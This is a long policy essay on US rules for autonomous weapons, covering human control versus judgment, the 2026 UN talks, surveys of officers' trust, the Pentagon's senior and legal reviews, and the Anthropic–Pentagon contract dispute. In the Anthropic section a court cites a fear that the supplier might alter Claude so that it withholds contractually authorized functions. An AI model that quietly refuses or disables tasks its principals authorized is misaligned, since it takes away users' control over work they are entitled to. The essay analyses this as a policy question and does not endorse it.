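Judgment and control often lead to the same answer. A ship's crew that switches the Phalanx to automatic on the open sea satisfies both, because the crew chose the mode and can stop the gun. An operator who approves every recommended strike without examining any of them satisfies neither, so if Abraham's account of Lavender is right, having a person approve each target would not have been enough under the American standard either.

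When the search drone loses its radio link with ten minutes left to fly, US policy lets it go on attacking if its commander intended that and the department approved the drone for such use. Whether this counts as meaningful human control depends on whether control must continue during the attack.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the UN group asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. If control beforehand is enough, the commander exercised it by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, and the two standards agree. If it is not, the drone has to stop attacking when the link fails.

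A drone that hunts soldiers on foot is a clearer case, because the American standard does not exclude it, while the ICRC would ban it even with an operator watching. But this difference comes from the ICRC's ban on that type of target, which a treaty could include without using the word "control". Specific rules on what a weapon may target and on whether someone must be able to call it off would settle more cases than the choice between "judgment" and "control".

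### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". In their view, "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They point out that in Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and means seeing that others carry out orders.

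Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the constraints and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the details as events unfold. For the search drone, this would mean giving it the purpose of the attack and the area where it may operate, and leaving the individual decisions to the machine.

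This describes well what a commander of many drones would do. But mission command depends on a human subordinate's judgment and legal responsibility. A lieutenant sent into the valley to destroy tanks who finds refugees there will understand that the commander would not want an attack, and will hold fire. The lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. The drone's classifier cannot conclude that the plan no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by answering "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

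"Command" may be a good word for what people do before launch, but a rule based on it would also need a safeguard for when circumstances change. If the machine cannot recognize such a change, the obvious safeguard is a person who can intervene, which restores much of what "control" was meant to secure.

### From the UN text to the decision of November 21

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of experts took over the discussions in 2017, and in 2024 it began drafting elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether that agreement would be binding.

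Much of the drafting concerned the legal force of single words. The day before the group finished, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had deleted a whole paragraph. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows Australia calling the revised draft a firm basis for consensus and Switzerland calling it the minimum needed to move forward.

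The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026. According to the chair, the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The United States uses the word "judgment" and had resisted "control."

The report also describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair stated for the record how he understood that description, according to a United Nations transcript. In his view, the classification depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said that people may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class counts as autonomous.

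The chair and the Pentagon therefore agree that a search drone sent after any tank of a given model is autonomous. They differ over a drone that could select its own targets but is always ordered to wait for approval. US policy treats it as semi-autonomous, but it would seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the chair's test.

Governments may have agreed on less than the consensus suggests. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Turkey joined the consensus but stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. If other governments read the text the same way, it would do little to restrict the search drone. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the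 last minute. Human Rights Watch thought the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was enough to begin negotiations.

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had suggested a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

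On November 21 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The deadline is some progress after more than a decade of discussion, but the parties did not decide whether the rules will be binding, and any party can still block the result. Until they agree, the search drone remains subject to existing law and to whatever policy its owner adopts.

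The United States has had more success with voluntary commitments. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Among other things, it calls on states to take appropriate care with military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not require a person to select each target.

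### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

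China's account was more general. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes it as calling for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

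Without a text, nobody can tell whether the two governments meant the same thing by human involvement, or whether either considers itself committed. Bessent's narrower version would hardly affect the search drone, because one drone searching a valley for tanks is not a major military operation, and a person launched it.

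## What service members and commanders expect

Many people in the US military believe that a person must approve every lethal attack. The directive requires only appropriate human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. The belief probably comes more from officers' procedures than from the directive, because those procedures assign particular people to identify a target, approve an attack and answer for the result.

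### The procedures behind the expectation

Before attacking, US forces normally need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. Under the rules card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003, soldiers who lacked that certainty were to ask the next commander up. To apply the same standard to the search drone, someone has to decide before launch what classifier score counts as reasonable certainty, without knowing what the drone will encounter.

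After a target is identified, someone with the authority to engage must still approve the attack. Orders reserve that authority to particular commanders depending on the kind of attack. A platoon leader may hold it in a firefight. A strike close enough to friendly troops to injure them is called "danger close" and needs the ground force commander's explicit permission, as Anderson, Blair and colleagues explain in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018).

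Air strikes close to friendly troops involve a joint terminal attack controller, who is usually on the ground with the troops. The controller talks to the aircrew, makes sure they are looking at the right target and clears them to attack. Only certified controllers may do this. Joint fires observers, who have less training, can describe a target to the controller but cannot control the strike.

Finally, military culture expects the officer who approved an attack to answer for it, even if the mistake began with someone else's report.

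An officer who has followed these procedures for twenty years has seen a named person approve nearly every attack, and could easily assume that department policy requires this. Crews of Patriot batteries and Phalanx guns have a different experience because their weapons have automatic modes. The expectation that a person will approve each attack is therefore likely to be strongest among people who fight on land, where the targets are often human and civilians are often nearby.

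### What officials say the policy is

Some senior officers have described the custom as a written rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person. He thought this requirement was "well within our current policies", and a news report on his remarks called it official policy.

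Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon before joining CSIS, corrected both men in the think tank's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement. Allen was clearly right about Pelini. Murray's words could also mean that he was setting a stricter limit than the policy does, which the policy allows.

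Pelini's mistake could have had practical consequences because he was responsible for developing defenses against drones. Allen points out that the directive allowed the kind of autonomy Pelini thought it prohibited and expressly exempted it from senior review. An engineer who believes a rule forbids a weapon will not propose it, so such a misunderstanding can block a useful defense even if no one decided against it.

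The confusion continued after the 2023 revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told a reporter that department policy ensured "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official also cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and a Phalanx in automatic mode is a counterexample. The official may have meant only that a person decides to switch the weapon on, but most readers would take the statement as a promise that a person selects each target.

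The official added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This part is consistent with the written policy. A commander who uses an unsupervised search drone is responsible for its attacks, even on vehicles the commander never saw. Officials may keep mentioning the human in the loop because a person is always responsible, and it is natural to assume that the same person always decides.

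Just Security observed in 2026 that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and warned that the confusion could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

### How much officers trust autonomous weapons

The most detailed evidence on US officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The military draws its future generals and admirals from the two colleges' students. Each officer read nine short descriptions of US Army forces using a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, how precise it was, how much it did by itself and how many civilians it harmed. Officers rated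 their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 after each description, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the technology | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

Officers trusted technology that shared control with a human more than they trusted either fully autonomous technology or manual operation. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another was willing to consider strikes "without a human to hold accountable" but wanted accuracy above 95 percent.

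The officers' skepticism seems milder than Lushenko's emphasis on it implies, since even fully autonomous technology scored above the middle of the scale. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, while going from the lowest to the highest level of civilian casualties lowered it by 0.31. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. The officers valued human control, but partly, it seems, as a way to avoid killing the wrong people. They might accept less of it over a weapon that reliably avoided doing so.

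Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, is based on a small sample of nearly 100 officers, whose usable answers produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko writes that these officers do not represent the US military as a whole. In November 2023 he repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the older officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. If the cadets keep these views as they rise through the ranks, the expectation of close human control could weaken.

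Trusting a weapon is also different from supporting its adoption. In another experiment, in October 2023, Lushenko gave war college officers scenarios that varied whether a human or a machine supervised the AI, and whether the AI fought on the battlefield or helped set strategy. The officers supported machine-supervised technology on the battlefield more than they trusted it (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that goes against their own preferences. If so, an officer who objects to an autonomous weapon in a survey might still order its use.

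### Australian cadets and American air controllers

The answers depend heavily on how a survey describes the machine. In early 2019 Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy on a combat mission alongside potentially lethal robots. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. The survey described four kinds of robot:

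1. A human operator controls every function.
2. Humans control the robot, but it performs some preprogrammed functions independently.
3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" about how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
4. The robot imitates human-level decision-making, sets its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

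The vast majority were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with the first two kinds. For the third, the share fell to 51.7 percent, and almost 52 percent of Army cadets were unwilling or unsure. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would refuse to deploy with the fourth kind, but their figures for the separate services do not show this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9 percent in the Navy, 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force, or about 47 percent overall. Many of the others were uncertain.

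The fourth robot is also far more autonomous than any weapon in this debate. The search drone, for example, does not set its own tasks or learn during a mission. Without supervision, it matches the third description, a robot that uses force in a predefined area according to its programming. Galliott and Wyatt treat that robot as roughly semi-autonomous, though it would not count as semi-autonomous under the directive. A narrow majority of these cadets were therefore willing to serve with something like an unsupervised search drone.

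Their reasons resembled those of the American officers. Over 86 percent rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, 75.5 percent said the same about losing human control, and 59.4 percent said so about unclear accountability.

In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 terminal attack controllers and fires observers, who direct air strikes, whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various hypothetical situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 percent preferred the crewed aircraft. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard, who criticized the study in War on the Rocks, cite a lower figure of 63 percent for cases that were very dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops. They add that the controllers had almost certainly never been in such a situation.

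Human pilots flew the drones in this study remotely. The study therefore shows that troops under fire wanted a pilot overhead who shared some of the danger, but it provides little direct evidence about software that selects targets. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) acknowledge in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that they used a snowball sample, in which participants recruit others, and captured attitudes at only one moment.

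Anderson and colleagues, who include Predator and Reaper drone pilots, compared these preferences with what controllers had done. In the fight against the Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close," meaning near friendly troops, and some were within 25 meters of them. Around Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's air strikes. Anderson and colleagues also object that fires observers may not control strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft.

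Although drone pilots have an interest in this argument, the strike figures are strong evidence that controllers were willing to rely on drones. The figures don't prove that controllers preferred drones in general. A Reaper could watch a street for hours and fire a small missile into an alley where a fighter's bomb would have killed friendly troops or civilians, so controllers may have chosen drones for that job even if they otherwise disliked them.

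Experience may also change the preference. Controllers who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more than other controllers did, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from the Center for a New American Security, predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

### What a hypothetical answer is worth

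Surveys like these show what people care about when their answers have no consequences. They are useful for comparisons, such as whether an officer worries more about autonomy or about civilian deaths, but they poorly predict what the same officer will do after two nights without sleep. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce that kind of stress. A cadet who is "unwilling to deploy" with a robot may also have no choice about deploying with one.

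Galliott and Wyatt expect that a unit will ignore a machine it does not trust, or leave it behind, whatever the doctrine says.

Newer surveys have not settled how much control officers want. Resnick Samotin (2026) tested whether 236 West Point cadets relied too much on AI recommendations, not whether they think a machine should be allowed to attack by itself. A 2025 Gallup poll asked 3,128 American adults, rather than soldiers, about developing AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent were opposed and 39 percent in favor, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was believed to be developing them. Because opinion shifted so much with one added condition, the poll is a weak guide to what the public would accept in a war.

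### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, bases his argument for human judgment on a decision he got wrong. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

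In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he thinks they cannot replace a person in close combat on land. A figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and a soldier works out which from context and behavior. Ramos writes that AI "computes; it does not judge", and he does not think more data and computing power will fix this.

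Ramos's own story is an awkward example because the mistaken order came from an experienced officer with well-trained men and several sources of information. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions between them. That supports using AI to advise the person who decides, but it does not show that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Showing that would require comparing their error rates in similar fights.

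A machine with the same information might well have fired too, since every report Ramos received pointed the same way. But an unmanned weapon can wait for better information because no one dies if it is destroyed, while Rangers who hold their fire may die. This applies only if its designers and commander let it wait and no friendly troops depend on it for protection.

Ramos makes a better case on responsibility. Everyone knew at once who had made the decision, and he could explain what he had believed and why. After a mistake by an autonomous weapon, investigators might have to question the commander who chose the area, the engineers who trained the classifier and the officials who approved it, each of whom could have acted reasonably. This is a good reason to identify a responsible person before launch, but not to require that person to approve every shot.

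His distinction between kinds of battlefield is also sensible. An empty valley where a drone searches for tanks is more like the open ocean than the street he describes. Using the same drone over a town, or using one that hunted people, would raise the problem that worries him.

### The military case for relaxing the expectation

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons can improve on the human record and make the use of force more ethical. This would require responsible design, suitable control measures and experienced operators who know the law of war. He thinks overregulating or banning the weapons would therefore be counterproductive, since it would deny armed forces a tool that could serve the aims of those who want a ban.

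Deptula's argument depends on how well the weapon is designed and who uses it. A well-designed search drone used by a careful commander may harm fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same valley, but a hastily designed one used by an untrained unit may harm more. Deptula has a strong reply to anyone who thinks human involvement is enough to make an attack ethical, but he gives no reason to relax human control before someone has shown that a particular weapon performs well.

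A January 2026 monograph from the US Army War College makes a narrower proposal: the department should define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the engagement process, and not fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. That would shift attention to the commander's decisions before launch.

This has advantages. A commander planning the search drone's mission at headquarters can study the valley, consult a lawyer and wait for another reconnaissance flight, while an operator watching a video feed may have only seconds to decide. But the commander cannot positively identify a vehicle that nobody has found yet, and can establish in advance only that the armored vehicles the drone is likely to find will be lawful targets. That may be reasonable in some places, but it is a weaker assurance than soldiers are used to, and the department should acknowledge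 that if it adopts the monograph's approach.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to insist on a limit that US policy did not contain. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

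Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company was not refusing all military work. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war against Iran.

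Talks failed, and in February President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work.

The disagreement over weapons follows from the directive. No US policy bans fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes those that comply with the law and pass any applicable reviews. Anthropic was asking the department to agree in a contract to a rule that many officers believed was already in force.

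The Pentagon has a serious argument for refusing. Decisions about how a country fights belong to its government, which answers to voters and courts. A military that depends on a supplier's permission may lose the use of a tool in the middle of an operation. If every supplier wrote its own rules, commanders would have to know which model each system used before using it.

Anthropic also had a reasonable case. A company knows a lot about its own model's weaknesses, and businesses commonly refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe or wrong. If the department always kept a human in the loop, as its official said in June, accepting the limit on weapons would have changed little in practice. The department wanted to keep the option of using Claude in such weapons, but its refusal does not prove that it planned to do so. It may have objected on principle to any supplier's veto.

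Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal bases. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the department considered necessary and authorized by contract.

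The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Neither ruling changed the policy on autonomous weapons, because the courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier. A different supplier could still accept "any lawful use".

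### When custom and policy diverge

A custom stricter than the written policy can prevent reckless attacks. It can also stop engineers from building a defense that the policy allows, as Pelini's misunderstanding might have done, or lead a lieutenant to leave a reliable drone unused.

But custom offers little protection once a commander has a strong reason to abandon it. Commanders can punish soldiers who break the rules of engagement, but those with authority over the rules can also rewrite them. One likely reason is fear of falling behind an enemy. Lushenko's evidence on this is mixed. In his 2023 article, officers tended to trust AI weapons more if they thought other countries' adoption of them compelled the United States to follow. In the larger set of scenarios, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology made no clear difference to their trust.

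Congress could turn part of the custom into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would have required that people be able to supervise these weapons, intervene, and take manual control. The draft would not have required a person to approve each target. Horowitz, the former official behind the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that legislation on the central role of humans in decisions to use force could make a difference.

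Suppose an army begins a war by requiring a controller to approve every vehicle its search drones attack. After two weeks of jamming, it has lost dozens of drones while they waited for approval. Headquarters then issues a new order that counts the commander's choice of area and time as approval. If the department has already cleared the drone for unsupervised use and the attacks remain lawful, the new order doesn't violate the directive. Soldiers who thought a human always had to decide on each attack would learn from the new order that this wasn't required.

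## How a new autonomous weapon is approved

Before a US commander may send out search drones to attack unsupervised, the Pentagon must approve them for that use. The main step is the directive's senior review. Three of the department's highest officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before units receive them.

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes the senior review from legal review and testing, which people often confuse with it. In the senior review, officials decide whether an autonomous weapon satisfies department policy. In a legal review, lawyers decide whether the weapon could be used lawfully. Testers establish what the weapon can and cannot do, and both reviews depend heavily on their results.

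### Which weapons skip the senior review

The Department of Defense directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review. A weapon skips it if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the department intend people to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment in order to defend a staffed base, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board, against a sudden or massed attack?
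- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment in order to defend a drone or other uncrewed vehicle on operations?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The Phalanx gun qualifies for an exemption under the second question as long as its crew can stop it. An exemption is reasonable for a weapon with such a narrow job, but the weapon can still do harm. The directive's word for equipment is "materiel". An aircraft is equipment even when it has a crew, but the directive does not address that case and leaves the definition to the department's dictionary.

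This exemption does not cover weapons that search for targets. If the search drone hunts tanks while an operator watches and can stop it, it still needs the senior review, because it is not defending a base, a ship or another drone. It does not need the review only if it always waits for an operator to select the target.

A weapon that skips the senior review must still go through testing, a legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. The purchasing rules must require the program to record why its weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not specify who should check that reasoning. A working group of officials will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if a service or agency asks, and a program that wrongly classed its supervised drone as defensive might never ask.

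### What the officials have to verify

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, must approve a weapon both before formal development and before fielding. A third official must also approve it each time. This is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, before fielding.

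For most programs, formal development begins once engineers have matured the main technologies and finished a preliminary design. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, not for tests, exercises or experiments. The definition explicitly covers prototypes, so a unit cannot use an unapproved autonomous drone in combat just because it is a prototype.

The officials must verify seven things each time, but the two lists differ.

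| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment and careful, lawful use |
| Limits of time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits people intend, or the weapon stops or gets further input | No separate item |
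| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
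| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine and use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's ethical principles | The use of AI will be consistent with those principles |
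| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second mostly covers results. This order is sensible because a design is much cheaper to change before production starts.

But only the first list has separate items for the limits of time and area and the risk to bystanders. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, which implies that a drone bought ready-made needs only the second. Cheap drones are the weapons that the department is most likely to buy this way. Their makers would still have to meet the directive's general rule about staying within intended limits, and realistic tests should show whether the drones do so. But three senior officials would not have to verify the time limits, the area limits and the risk to bystanders individually.

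The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares both reviews. It includes representatives of the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes contractors but also independent experts. Horowitz, who presented the directive in 2023, told reporters that the group's job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, who still decide. Breaking Defense also quotes him as saying that the new version "doesn't change the approval requirements".

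Neither the lists nor the rest of the directive gives a figure for acceptable risk. But the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions, so its drafters evidently thought such thresholds were possible.

### The search drone under review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches for and attacks any of four enemy tank models without human supervision. It sends its request to the policy under secretary's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. At this stage the Army has a preliminary design, an early version of the classifier and a plan for testing.

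Human judgment is the hardest item for the Army to satisfy with this drone, because the operator does nothing after launch. The Army might answer that the commander must draw the search area on a screen over recent reconnaissance pictures, and that the drone will not launch if the pictures are more than a few hours old. It could address the limits on time and area by showing that the drone stops attacking when it can no longer establish its position. To protect bystanders, it might propose to use the drone only in open country away from villages, and to require a high classifier score before the drone treats anything as a tank. The officials should send the request back if the test plan relies on pictures of clean tanks in good light.

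If the officials approve, engineers build the drone, and the Army returns with results for the second review. By then it must show that commanders who plan these missions understand what the classifier gets wrong, and that engineers can correct a fault quickly. Suppose the drone sometimes mistook a dusty combine harvester for a tank in tests. The officials could refuse approval, or approve the drone only for deserts and other places where nobody farms. The directive treats each approval as having a scope, which includes the weapon's missions, surroundings and targets, though it does not mention conditional approvals by name.

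A year later the Army wants the drone to attack supply trucks as well. This change needs a new senior review before formal development of the new version and again before fielding. The airframe and radio may be identical, but army trucks look much more like civilian vehicles than tanks do. Adding a fifth tank model that closely resembles the other four would probably not need a new review.

Five kinds of change can take a weapon outside its approval: changes in its target set, its algorithms, its missions, its intended surroundings and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. Moving the drone from an empty valley to the edge of a town could therefore require a new review, even if its software stayed the same. The arrival of an enemy who is good at making decoys could also require one.

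The directive requires a new review only if the new version differs so "substantially" that it falls outside what the officials approved before. Whether it does depends largely on how broadly they worded the first approval. An approval for four tank models in open country would clearly exclude trucks, but if the approval covered "military vehicles", the Army could argue that trucks were included from the start. The department does not publish the approvals, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of wording is usual.

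Retraining is a harder case because the classifier's code may stay the same while its outputs change, so it is unclear whether the result counts as a substantially different algorithm. An army at war would want to update the classifier every few weeks with new pictures from the front, and Wood and Hamilton see strong operational grounds for doing so. They also warn that small changes to training data can shift a model's behavior significantly, in ways that are often hard to trace. The most useful test would be whether the retrained classifier makes different mistakes, but Wood and Hamilton note that measuring them can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version.

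The army should at least know when its classifier has changed. The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's revision also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

### The legal review

Unlike the senior review, the legal review also covers new weapons with no autonomy. Its best-known source is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that is party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

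The United States has not joined the protocol but has conducted legal reviews since 1974 as a matter of policy, as Michael Meier of Georgetown University's law school explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). The ICRC has suggested that the duty to conduct reviews arguably binds every state, including those that haven't joined. The Pentagon disagrees, arguing that too few states conduct reviews out of a sense of legal obligation for a general rule to have formed. The dispute would matter mainly if a future secretary of defense wanted to drop the reviews for some class of weapon, because the department can rewrite its own policy.

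There is no official count of the states that conduct such reviews. Article 36 does not require governments to publish their reviews or even to report that they have a procedure, so a state that has never mentioned one may be reviewing weapons without disclosing it or may not be reviewing them at all.

Under Army rules, lawyers first review a weapon early in its development and must complete a final review before the Army fields it. Meier writes that the reviews are centralized in the Pentagon, where a senior lawyer designated by the service's judge advocate general conducts them. The lawyer mainly considers three questions.

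1. Does a treaty or other rule specifically prohibit this kind of weapon, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
2. Does it cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury that serves no military purpose?
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it at a particular military target or limit its effects as the law requires?

The first two questions are easy to answer for the search drone. No treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, and the drone carries an ordinary anti-armor warhead that does the same damage whether a person or a classifier picked the target. The third question is difficult because the classifier aims the weapon.

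To answer it, a lawyer needs to know how often the drone attacks the wrong thing, in what terrain and weather, and what it does when the enemy jams it. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because the share of wrong targets also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the classifier recognizes 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 20 tanks and no other vehicles, it would pick out 19 tanks and nothing else. In a valley with 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, it would also pick out about 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its chosen targets would be civilian. A commander could reasonably send the drone out alone in the desert but not in the valley.

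The drone is therefore not indiscriminate by nature, since people could use it lawfully in at least one place. Most weapons will pass this test for the same reason, so the legal review is a poor way to stop a bad weapon that has some lawful use. The lawyer's most useful contribution may be a written limit on where and how units may use the drone, which a commander can consult before a mission. The people who order each attack remain responsible for its lawfulness.

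Frequent software changes also make this process harder. Meier does not think every modification needs a new review, but he thinks a significant one may. He also worries that if units buy and modify small drones themselves, weapons could reach the battlefield before any lawyer has looked at them. He proposes letting military lawyers in the field conduct reviews, with help from Pentagon specialists. In Ukraine, soldiers have adapted drones to drop grenades and carry anti-tank munitions, and a lawyer attached to a brigade could assess a change like that in an afternoon.

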